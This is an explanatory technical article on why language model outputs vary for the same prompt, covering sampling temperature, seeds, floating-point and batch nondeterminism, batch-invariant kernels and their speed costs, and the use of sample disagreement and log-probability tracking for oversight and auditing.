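# Variation in Language Model Outputs: A Fault to Remove or a Signal for Oversight

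## What it means for a model's output to vary

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service agents give the model a prompt and treat the continuation as an answer or as an instruction to carry out. When someone submits the same prompt twice, the two continuations often differ. "Output variability" means such differences in output for the same input.

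People who run language models disagree about what to do when outputs vary. Some want to remove the variation because a program that gives two answers to one question is hard to test and audit. Others produce it on purpose, because if ten tries at one question give five different answers, the model is probably unreliable on that question and a person should check its answers. Both groups use the word "nondeterminism", but mostly for different mechanisms.

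### From a prompt to a token

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a single step of generation for a customer-support agent. The network condenses the whole prompt into a list of numbers and compares that list with a learned list for each token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Each comparison yields a raw score, called a logit. In their simplified example, the prompt is "refund order please" and the next token has only four candidates, each standing for an action the agent could take.

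Raw scores can be negative and they don't sum to anything in particular, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Dividing by a small $T$ widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets more of the probability. A large $T$ shrinks the gaps and flattens the distribution.

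| Next token | Raw score | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 |
| escalate the case to a human | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 |
| ask a clarifying question | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 |

The same weights, prompt and arithmetic produce the same table every time. Any randomness enters when the software picks a token from it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. The temperature formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$, so software that offers "temperature zero" usually decodes greedily at that setting.

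Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities. The software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number, and picks the token whose segment contains that number. At $T = 1$, "look up the order" covers 0 to 0.637 and "escalate" covers 0.637 to 0.839, so 0.70 selects "escalate". At $T = 0.5$, "look up the order" covers 0 to 0.869, so the same number selects it instead.

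In this example the setting does more than change the style of the replies. At $T = 1$ the agent hands about one case in five to a human, at $T = 0.5$ about one in eleven, and under greedy decoding none. An engineer who lowered the temperature to get tidier wording would also have changed which customers reach a person. (Real tokenizers split the name of an action into several tokens, but the runs still part ways at the first token that differs.)

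The decoder appends each token to the text and the whole calculation starts again on the longer text, so one early difference can change everything after it. Small differences can also matter a good deal when software acts on the output. Hydari and Iqbal compare a database query for customers whose status is "active" with one for customers who are "active" or "pending", which differs by only a few tokens but returns a different set of customers.

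A seed makes sampling repeatable. Pseudo-random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, and the seed sets its starting state, so the same seed gives the same draws in the same order. Hydari and Iqbal argue this by induction. If two copies of a model have identical text so far and identical generator states, they compute the same probabilities, make the same draw and append the same token, so their text and generator states still match at the next step. The argument assumes that identical text always gives identical probabilities, an assumption that often fails on a shared server.

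Commercial providers therefore qualify their promises of repeatable output. On its *Advanced usage* page, OpenAI offers a seed for "(mostly) deterministic" outputs and a fingerprint that changes when the company alters its systems. Microsoft warns that responses can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match. Some providers have withdrawn the controls altogether. From Claude Opus 4.7 onward, Anthropic rejects any request that sets a non-default temperature, and it notes in its documentation that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic also tells developers to leave out the sampling settings.

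Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning. A developer's blog post, *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature*, cites Google's documentation in reporting that those two models accept a temperature setting but ignore it. This is arguably worse than returning an error, since old code keeps running and its author may not notice the change. Operators using one of these Claude or newer Gemini models cannot select greedy decoding.

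### Variation that comes from arithmetic

In September 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which includes an experiment that isolates the other mechanism. He ran the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, which removes sampling. The runs produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

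Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition can change the result. In floating-point arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch. The batch's size depends on traffic and affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The effect on token scores is usually too small to matter, but it can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. This is called numerical nondeterminism, and the fix that He proposes is batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it.

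Numerical nondeterminism persists when sampling is switched on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several processors, batch sizes and models, and found that the shifts can significantly affect the generated text at temperatures above zero. This probably happens because the borders between the stretches on the line from 0 to 1 move slightly, so a draw close to a border can land on the other side of it even with a fixed seed. Models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive, and short answers are less affected because they have fewer tokens that could change. Without a fixed seed, nobody would notice these effects, since the draws differ from run to run anyway.

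Much of what users experience as inconsistency comes from changes in the model's input. If an agent consults a live database and a record changes overnight, the model receives a different prompt the next morning, and no setting on the model will remove that difference.

### Identical bits, stable distributions, stable meaning

"The same output" can mean at least three things, and Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, give each a name.

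Bitwise determinism, the strictest standard, requires the same prompt to produce a bit-for-bit identical sequence, whatever else the server is doing. Distributional reproducibility lets individual answers differ but requires their frequencies to remain stable. If the support agent escalates 20% of refund disputes under one set of seeds, it should escalate about 20% under another set or on different hardware. Semantic stability requires only that the meaning or the task's outcome stay the same when someone repeats the request or rewords it slightly.

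A system can meet one of these goals and miss another. The Feynman completions fail the bitwise test at the 103rd token, but the facts still agree at that point because Queens is part of New York City. A greedy agent on a perfectly repeatable server could always give bitwise identical answers to the same prompt and still be unstable in meaning, if it approved a refund every time a customer wrote one sentence and refused it every time the customer added a comma. An agent that is wrong in a steady 30% of runs is also reproducible, in the sense that its distribution of outputs is stable, even though it performs badly.

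The goals also differ in how they are checked. Two different strings are enough to show that bitwise determinism has failed. Checking a distribution takes many runs, more than people tend to expect. An escalation rate of 20% measured over 100 runs has a standard error of four percentage points, so a later measurement of 26% would not show that anything had changed. To check semantic stability, someone or something has to judge whether two differently worded texts give the same answer.

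### The two positions

He argues that engineers can and should trace inference nondeterminism to a cause and remove it. He calls it defeatism to assume that, because these systems are "already 'probabilistic'", a little unexplained numerical difference does no harm and one may as well loosen the tolerance on the failing test. Unexplained differences make research hard to reproduce and can hide real bugs. He does not propose to remove the variation that comes from sampling, which he describes as unsurprising.

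Joshi and colleagues observe that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, so keeping only one answer per prompt discards useful information. An operator who sees only the greedy answer misses both the correct solution the model would have reached by another route and the harmful completion that appears once in several hundred runs. They conclude that determinism should not be the default for deployment or evaluation, and support this with experiments on robustness, reasoning and safety. They grant that deterministic modes "remain indispensable" for debugging, regression testing (checking that a software change has not broken something that used to work) and certain kinds of training.

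*Defeating Nondeterminism*, by He, is mainly about numerical nondeterminism, while the paper by Joshi and colleagues, whose subtitle says that deterministic inference "kills", is mainly about sampling. They therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Joshi and colleagues seem too quick to equate greedy decoding at temperature zero with the "deterministic inference" that batch-invariant software is meant to deliver. Batch-invariant software keeps the table of probabilities the same from run to run. A separate setting determines whether the decoder picks the most probable token or samples from the whole table.

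Joshi and colleagues also list the absence of sampling among the requirements for bitwise determinism, but the induction in *The Token Not Taken* requires only that the state of the random number generator be known. A team that controls its own server could therefore meet most of what each side asks for by drawing ten answers under ten recorded seeds, studying how they differ, and replaying all ten exactly a month later.

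The remaining disputes are over whether a deployed system should give one canonical answer per prompt by default and whether bitwise repeatability is worth the loss of speed.

### Oversight and two kinds of error

Oversight ordinarily means that a person can notice a wrong output and correct it before it does damage. Nobody reads every reply of a busy support agent, so some rule has to select the ones a person will read. Escalation means passing a case to a person or to a more expensive check.

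In the toy table, escalation is one of the model's possible outputs, and whether it happens depends on a single draw. The operator can instead use a rule outside the model, based on disagreement between samples. The operator runs the same request ten times before acting on it, computes the agreement rate (the share of answers that match the most common one), and escalates when that rate is low. With free text, answers that differ in wording can still match in meaning, as "thirty days" and "a month" probably should. One way to handle this is semantic entropy, which measures how widely answers spread over different meanings.

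An agreement rate also means little without the sampling temperature. With the same raw scores, the chance that ten draws from the table are all "look up the order" is about 1% at $T = 1$ and about 25% at $T = 0.5$.

How many errors such a rule catches depends on whether they vary between samples. Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a laptop, and the correct answer is 30 days. A model with no information about the policy might answer 14 days in one sample, 60 in the next and 45 after that. These are varying errors, and the rule can detect them because the samples disagree. Another model, whose training data contained an outdated version of the policy, might answer 60 days every time. This is a repeated error, which the rule misses because the samples agree, as they could if the answer were correct.

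Under greedy decoding, an operator can't tell the two cases apart, even by rerunning the question, because either model will repeat its wrong answer each time (numerical effects aside).

The boundary between errors that repeat across samples and errors that vary is not sharp. If a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.95, ten samples will all contain it about 60% of the time, and the error will look repeated. With twenty samples, this falls to about 36%. Whether an error counts as repeated therefore depends on the number of samples and the temperature.

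### AUROC

Researchers usually compare detectors for wrong answers by their AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

Suppose a team checks five answers by hand and finds three correct and two wrong. Its risk score is disagreement, defined as one minus the agreement rate. The correct answers score 0.0, 0.1 and 0.4, and the wrong ones score 0.2 and 0.6. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one, and the wrong answer has the higher score in five of them. The exception is the pair 0.2 and 0.4. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

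Now suppose the wrong answer scoring 0.2 had been a repeated error, so that all its samples agreed and its score was 0.0. It ties with one correct answer, which counts as half a win, and loses to the other two. The total drops to 3.5 out of 6, an AUROC of about 0.58, which is not much better than guessing, even though the detector is the same and only one error has changed. A high AUROC measured on mostly varying errors is therefore weak evidence of how well the same detector would do where most errors repeat.

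AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would leave it unchanged. An operator therefore cannot use it to choose the score at which to escalate a case, or to estimate how many cases a day would go to staff.

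## Making output repeatable

Anyone who wants the same output for the same prompt has to control how the software picks tokens, which random numbers it uses, what the model receives, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Settings and careful records are enough to control the first three. Controlling the order of addition requires replacing part of the software that runs the model, which customers of a hosted API can't do.

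### Temperature, seed and versions

The first step is to set the temperature to zero, which removes sampling. Operators who run their own server with open-source software such as vLLM or SGLang can do this with one parameter. Fewer hosted models now offer the setting. Anthropic has removed it from its recent Claude models, and OpenAI has removed it from some of its own. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer reports that requesting a temperature of 0.2 returns the error "Only the default (1) value is supported". Support also varies between versions in the same model family. In another thread there, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a user complains that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request doesn't mention reasoning, but GPT-5 does not.

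The effect of a temperature setting can also depend on how the request reaches the model. LiteLLM and OpenRouter are gateways that forward requests to many providers. LiteLLM's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists non-default temperatures among the settings that return an error. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, a request to Claude Sonnet 5 with a temperature setting succeeds, but the setting has no effect.

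| Model and route | What a request for temperature 0 does |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later, Anthropic's API | Returns an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter | Succeeds, with no effect |
| GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's API | Returns an error |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's API | Works if the request doesn't ask for reasoning |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's API | Succeeds, with no effect |
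| Open model on the operator's own server | Switches to greedy decoding |

A successful request is therefore weak evidence that the temperature setting took effect. One quick check is to request a random five-digit number, or anything else with many acceptable answers, twenty times at temperature zero. If the model returns a dozen different numbers without reasoning at length first, the setting is almost certainly not in force, because rounding differences would seldom produce more than a few variants of such a short answer.

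Some developers miss being able to set the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer who works in healthcare calls limiting variability "a valuable control for clinical risk". Another, in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, wants a substitute for the "deterministic-ish" output that temperature zero used to give. The arithmetic below shows that this output was only roughly deterministic.

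An operator who wants to sample outputs and be able to replay them needs a seed. OpenAI's guide still describes one, but according to *OpenAI Chat Completions*, an unofficial reference, OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject the seed parameter and any request for several answers at once. This evidence is weak, and a single test request would show whether a particular model accepts a seed.

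Even on a private server a seed needs some care. An ordinary sampler serves a whole batch of requests at once, so the draw that one request gets can depend on its neighbours. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the group behind SGLang describes a replacement. A hash function turns the request's seed into a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, and the software picks

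$$\arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i).$$

With noise of this shape, called Gumbel noise, each token has the highest total with exactly its softmax probability. For example, the support agent's four scores in the earlier table are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 at $T = 1$. If the hash gives 0.3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the noise terms are −0.19, 2.25, 0.37 and −0.48, and the totals are 2.31, 3.60, 1.37 and −1.48. The second total is the highest, so the agent escalates. The same seed will produce the same noise tomorrow, regardless of who else is using the server.

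SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documentation gives 42 as the default seed in deterministic mode. Someone who measures disagreement by sending the same prompt ten times without specifying a seed would therefore get ten identical answers, which would look like perfect agreement. They would need to set a different seed for each request.

Reusing a seed repeats the same random draws, but the text will be the same only if the model and its input are also unchanged. A dated model name, where the provider offers one, guards against a silent upgrade. For agents, Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing or replaying the whole context the agent assembles, including retrieved documents, memory, the list of tools and the policies in force. They suggest using recorded tool outputs or snapshots instead of live databases. Parser versions, validation rules and timeouts should also be fixed, since a timeout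 can change what an agent does next even when the model's text is the same. On a private server, the operator should also record the version of the serving software and the type and number of GPUs.

The output can still vary after these steps. LMSYS ran the open model Qwen3-8B on its own hardware with prompts cut from one long text, and batched them at random over 50 trials. At one prompt length, the model produced 18 different outputs.

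### A sum that depends on its order

Most servers run language models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only seven binary digits after the leading one. The next number it can represent above 1 is 1.0078125, and the hardware rounds anything in between to the nearer of the two. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. Working it through gives

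$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 \;\to\; 0.0043 + 1 \;\to\; 1.0078125$$

$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1 + 0.0027 \;\to\; 1$$

The exact answer is 1.0043. When the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough to bring the total past the halfway point, 1.0039. When each is added to 1 separately, rounding removes it. In the 32-bit format FP32, which keeps 23 binary digits, both orders give the same result here. But with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order changes the last digits even in FP32.

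Longer sums can produce more different totals, depending on the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the exact sum is zero. A language model computes sums with thousands of terms in every layer. If the hardware always added them in the same order, the rounding would be the same every time and would not affect repeatability.

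### From a busy server to a different word

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the changing order does not come from a GPU's parallel cores finishing at unpredictable times, and the evidence favours its view. It is disputing a common explanation, and quotes a passage in which Yuan and colleagues attribute the order to thread scheduling. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives bit-for-bit the same product each time, and a typical pass from prompt to token scores contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran every test sequence alone twice as a control, and the chosen tokens were identical in every valid run.

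The batch size is what changes. In another test, Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the top row of a block of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows have no effect on the first row's result, but the two results differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms run up to a million.

The order of addition changes because the software tries to keep the GPU busy. When a prompt arrives at a nearly idle server, giving each sum to one core would leave most of the cores unused, so the software splits long sums into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and adds the subtotals. When the same prompt shares a batch with two hundred others, there is enough work for each core to take a whole sum, so the software doesn't split them, and the same numbers are added in a different order. A server that received the same set of requests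 twice would give the same answers twice, but the variation looks random to users because they can't see or control the other requests.

In an example from Yuan and colleagues, two greedy runs on the same question produced the same text until the change in order altered one word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have". These probabilities are consistent with a drop of about 0.125 in the score of "know" and no change in the other scores. For scores between 16 and 32, 0.125 is one step of bfloat16, so a single rounding step was probably enough to change the word and, with it, the rest of the answer.

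The example also fits the measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility*, which covers four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, with 50 runs of each configuration. The raw scores varied by similar amounts across the whole range of probabilities, but the probabilities themselves varied noticeably only between about 0.1 and 0.9. This is because, under softmax, a small change $\delta$ in a token's score changes its probability by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. With $\delta = 0.125$, that is about three percentage points at $p = 0.5$ and about a tenth of a point at $p = 0.99$. Model size made little difference in a family running from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. These results suggest that an operator may be able to use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how exposed a task is to this variation, by counting the steps at which two candidates have similar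 probabilities.

### How often it happens

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted how often a model's top token changes with the batch. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on each sequence alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the results over 32,640 steps. The top token flipped 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in FP16, and never in FP32. FP16 is also a 16-bit format, but has three more binary digits of precision than bfloat16. In a similar FP16 run, all 62 flips occurred where the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of steps.

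Even if at most one token in a hundred flips, many answers can differ, because each answer has many tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a fine-tuned version of the same model flipped at 197 of roughly 30,000 steps, or about one in 150. Its answers averaged 119 tokens, and 53.8% of the answers differed between the two batch sizes. At that flip rate, nearly every answer of 1,000 tokens would differ somewhere.

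Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, are therefore the most vulnerable. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of each model's accuracy across the set-ups on the thirty competition problems of AIME 2024.

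| Model | bfloat16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

On thirty problems, 9.15 points is a difference of nearly three correct answers, caused by a change of hardware or batch size. The length of the first model's answers also varied, with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. Some of the contrast between the two kinds of model comes from their length limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens often have nearly equal probabilities in reasoning models. All four models are small by current standards, but Thinking Machines Lab saw the same effect in a model with 235 billion parameters.

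Studies disagree on whether large or small batches make output more repeatable. *Beyond Reproducibility* reports that variation grows with batch size. Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no relation over a 32-fold range of batch sizes. They did find that variation depends erratically on sequence length. With sequences of 512 tokens, the gap between the leading scores did not change at any batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, it was stable in batches of 32 but changed at more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16. A test at only one length could therefore show perfect repeatability by luck, and the result might not hold once users write shorter prompts.

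### Batch-invariant kernels

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on the GPU. A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the only three operations in a standard language model that add up long lists of numbers: RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention.

RMSNorm rescales the list of $d$ numbers that represents a token, so that their typical size is about 1:

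$$y_k = \frac{w_k\, x_k}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}}$$

where the $w_k$ are learned weights. The sum under the root is the only place where order matters. The fix is to let one core do the entire sum for a token. In a large batch each core works through several tokens one after another, which leaves the order within each sum unchanged. In a small batch some cores sit idle. An ordinary kernel would split the sums to use them, while the batch-invariant one accepts the waste, which is tolerable because small batches finish quickly anyway.

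In matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a sum of products. Kernels cut the result into tiles, often 128 by 128, and give each tile to a core. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 makes only 64 tiles, too few to occupy a large GPU, so ordinary kernels also split the individual sums (Split-K). GPUs also have special instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and instructions for different block sizes may add in different orders. An ordinary library switches between these instructions as the batch size changes. Thinking Machines Lab compiles one configuration and uses it for every size, which is about 20% slower than Nvidia's own library. The slowdown is greatest for very small batches, because most of each block is empty.

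Attention is the hardest of the three. It compares the current token with all the earlier ones and adds up information from them, and the order of the additions can depend on how the server splits the text. Servers keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache. Suppose the kernel works in blocks of 32, and there are 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. If the kernel handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Without a cache, the same 128 tokens fill exactly four blocks, so the subtotals differ. Writing the new tokens into the cache first and then making one pass over everything fixes this.

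Leaving cores idle would make attention too slow. A model generating text handles one new token per request at a time, and with a long context a single core would take far too long to compute the sum, so the kernel has to split it. The usual method works out how many pieces would fill the GPU and divides the text evenly, for example 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. If the load changes and filling the GPU takes eight pieces, the boundaries change. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, those 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232, and longer texts have more pieces. Fixing the number of pieces wouldn't help, because the boundaries would still depend on how much text the server handles in one pass.

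SGLang needed one more change because it processes long prompts in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens. If two users each send a 6,000-token prompt, the first chunk by default holds all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, so the length of the first prompt determines where the second is cut. In deterministic mode, SGLang cuts prompts only at multiples of the fixed piece size, here 2,048 tokens, and leaves the remainder for the next chunk.

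### What the kernels achieve and what they cost

Thinking Machines Lab then repeated the Feynman test with the batch-invariant kernels, and all 1,000 completions were identical. With ordinary kernels, the test had produced 80 distinct texts. Those texts split into only two groups at token 103, so nearly all of the variation arose from later near-ties.

To test speed, Thinking Machines Lab used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU and requested 1,000 sequences of 90 to 110 tokens. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel cut this to 42, still about 60% longer than standard vLLM. The lab had not put much effort into optimisation.

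LMSYS built on these kernels in SGLang. In its tests of deterministic mode, every prompt gave one output over 50 trials. The extra running time depended on the attention software and on the length of the text, as measured on 256 requests to Qwen3-8B with inputs and outputs of equal length:

| Attention software | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 43% | 46% | 24% |
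| FlashAttention 3 | 27% | 30% | 36% |
| Triton | 55% | 45% | 45% |

LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for the first two backends and compares it with the 61.5% implied by the Thinking Machines figures. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different workloads and started from different server software. LMSYS switched off the radix cache, which reuses work when prompts share an opening, in both normal and deterministic modes. According to SGLang's documentation, FlashInfer still can't use that cache in deterministic mode, so an operator whose prompts all begin with the same long instructions would lose more speed with FlashInfer than the table suggests. LMSYS recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

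Batch invariance is still a beta feature in vLLM. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation, operators turn it on by setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1. Support began with Nvidia's H- and B-series processors and now extends to older Nvidia cards, AMD Instinct and Intel hardware. The developers have validated the feature on models including several from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. They warn that it may slow performance but give no figure. In *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), a list of outstanding work, they class prefix caching and speculative decoding (in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together) as "nice to have". The list also includes AMD support, which has since been added, so other entries may be out of date too.

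Operators should test these methods on their own hardware before relying on them. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's first version with several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on their machines, although they did not test the model that the developers had used. The software has changed considerably since, but the developer's blog post *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a vLLM test that sometimes fails on Nvidia's L4 cards and passes on other hardware. The test compares greedy output with and without speculative decoding, which should match when batch invariance is on. SGLang includes determinism tests that should report one unique sample each. Operators should run such tests at realistic prompt lengths and under realistic load, because the problem can easily go undetected at some lengths.

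Batch invariance also doesn't guarantee the same output when the number of GPUs changes. When a model is too big for one GPU, several share each calculation and add their partial results, so going from four GPUs to eight changes the order of addition. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, treats this as a separate problem that batch-invariant kernels don't solve. A team that wants to replay an incident later therefore also needs either the same number of GPUs or software that keeps the order of addition constant.

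### Higher precision, selective checks and fine-tuning

An operator with little traffic and a private server can simply run requests one at a time instead. This keeps the batch size constant but wastes most of the GPU's capacity.

Running the model in FP32 makes flips rare without new kernels. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged somewhere across twelve set-ups in bfloat16, against 2.2% in FP32. The set-ups included different types and numbers of GPU, which batch-invariant kernels don't cover. FP32 takes twice the memory and time of bfloat16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before use. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%, but the arithmetic still runs in 32 bits, which probably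 leaves much of the slowdown. For comparing models, they recommend repeated sampling with error bars where resources allow, and FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run.

Two other methods run at normal speed and check the result. *LLM-42*, a system from Microsoft, generates tokens with ordinary kernels and replays them with a fixed order of addition. It keeps the tokens that are certain to repeat and rolls back the others. Only the traffic that needs determinism incurs the overhead, which would suit a company that must be able to replay its refund decisions but not its other conversations. MarginGate, which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty summarise, rechecks a step only when the top two scores are close. It rechecked 18.56% of steps on Llama-3.1-8B.

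Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty themselves asked whether training could make near-ties rarer, so that repeatability would cost nothing at run time. They fine-tuned small models with an extra penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; m - (z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})\bigr)$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual training loss, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the model's two highest scores. The penalty applies only when the gap between them is smaller than $m$, which the researchers set to twice the 99.9th percentile of the score changes they had measured. They doubled it because the top score may fall by that amount while the second rises by the same amount. The penalty trains the model to score its first choice clearly above its second, whether or not the first choice is correct. An earlier version that favoured the correct token backfired, because lifting a token from third or seventh place created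 new near-ties.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, the penalty reduced flips from 197 to 128 and the share of answers that diverged from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell from 35.94% to 33.06%. That looks like a poor trade for most operators, because they would lose almost three points of accuracy and more than a third of answers would still change with the batch. The remaining flips happened at the same typical gap as before, so a checker such as MarginGate could not safely lower its threshold. The effect did not carry over to programming problems, and the researchers trained only models with up to about half a billion parameters.

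## Deciding when to fix the output and when to sample

In the tests so far, batch-invariant kernels slowed servers by roughly a quarter to three fifths. Greedy decoding takes no extra compute, but it shows only one of the answers the model could give. Whether either is worth using depends on what the operator wants to find out.

### Incidents, tests and audits

Suppose the support agent refunds a customer who had no right to a refund. A saved transcript shows what the agent did, which is enough for many incidents, but replay also lets an investigator run experiments. The investigator can rerun the case, get the same refund, then delete one sentence from the customer's message and run it again. If the refund disappears on a repeatable server, the deletion caused the change. On an ordinary server, the cause might instead be a different random draw or a different batch. Even on a repeatable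 server, one comparison is weak evidence of how the agent usually treats that sentence, because a small edit can change the outcome when two options are almost equally likely. A careful investigator would repeat the pair of runs under several seeds.

Repeatability helps regression tests mainly when the model hasn't changed. If engineers tidy up the code that assembles the prompts, a repeatable server should return exactly the same tokens as before, and a single different token points to a mistake. Once the model changes, most long answers will differ somewhere, and an exact comparison can't show whether a difference is an improvement or a fault. The team then has to compare success rates over many answers.

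An auditor may want to check that a provider ran the model it promised. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that records the seed and decoding settings in a receipt for each output. Its developers ran a 1,000-prompt benchmark on two machines with H100 GPUs and computed a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each prompt, its token scores and its output. All the hashes matched across 10,000 runs. Between an A100 and an H100, the scores differed by about 10⁻⁷, which is enough to change a hash, so the auditor needs the same type of GPU.

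*DiFR* (2025) presents a less strict check. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model with the provider's seed and measures how far the provider's tokens differ from those the copy predicts. Because both use the same random draws, rounding noise explains only a few differences. The method detected a model compressed to 4-bit weights with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. Such audits therefore seem to need a shared seed more than bit-identical results, though they also need a copy of the model.

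### Noticing that a hosted model has changed

Customers of a hosted API usually have no copy, and the provider may change the model without telling them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, propose a cheap way to notice. They send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log probabilities (logarithms of the token probabilities) that some APIs return for the top 5 to 20 candidates. Numerical nondeterminism makes these numbers fluctuate, so the researchers compare averages from two periods:

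$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of tokens observed. To judge whether $S$ is large, they pool the samples, split them at random many times, and count how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as $S$.

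They tested this method on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. It reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for comparing the text of the answers. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks with this method would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint, compared with $332 and $146 for the other two.

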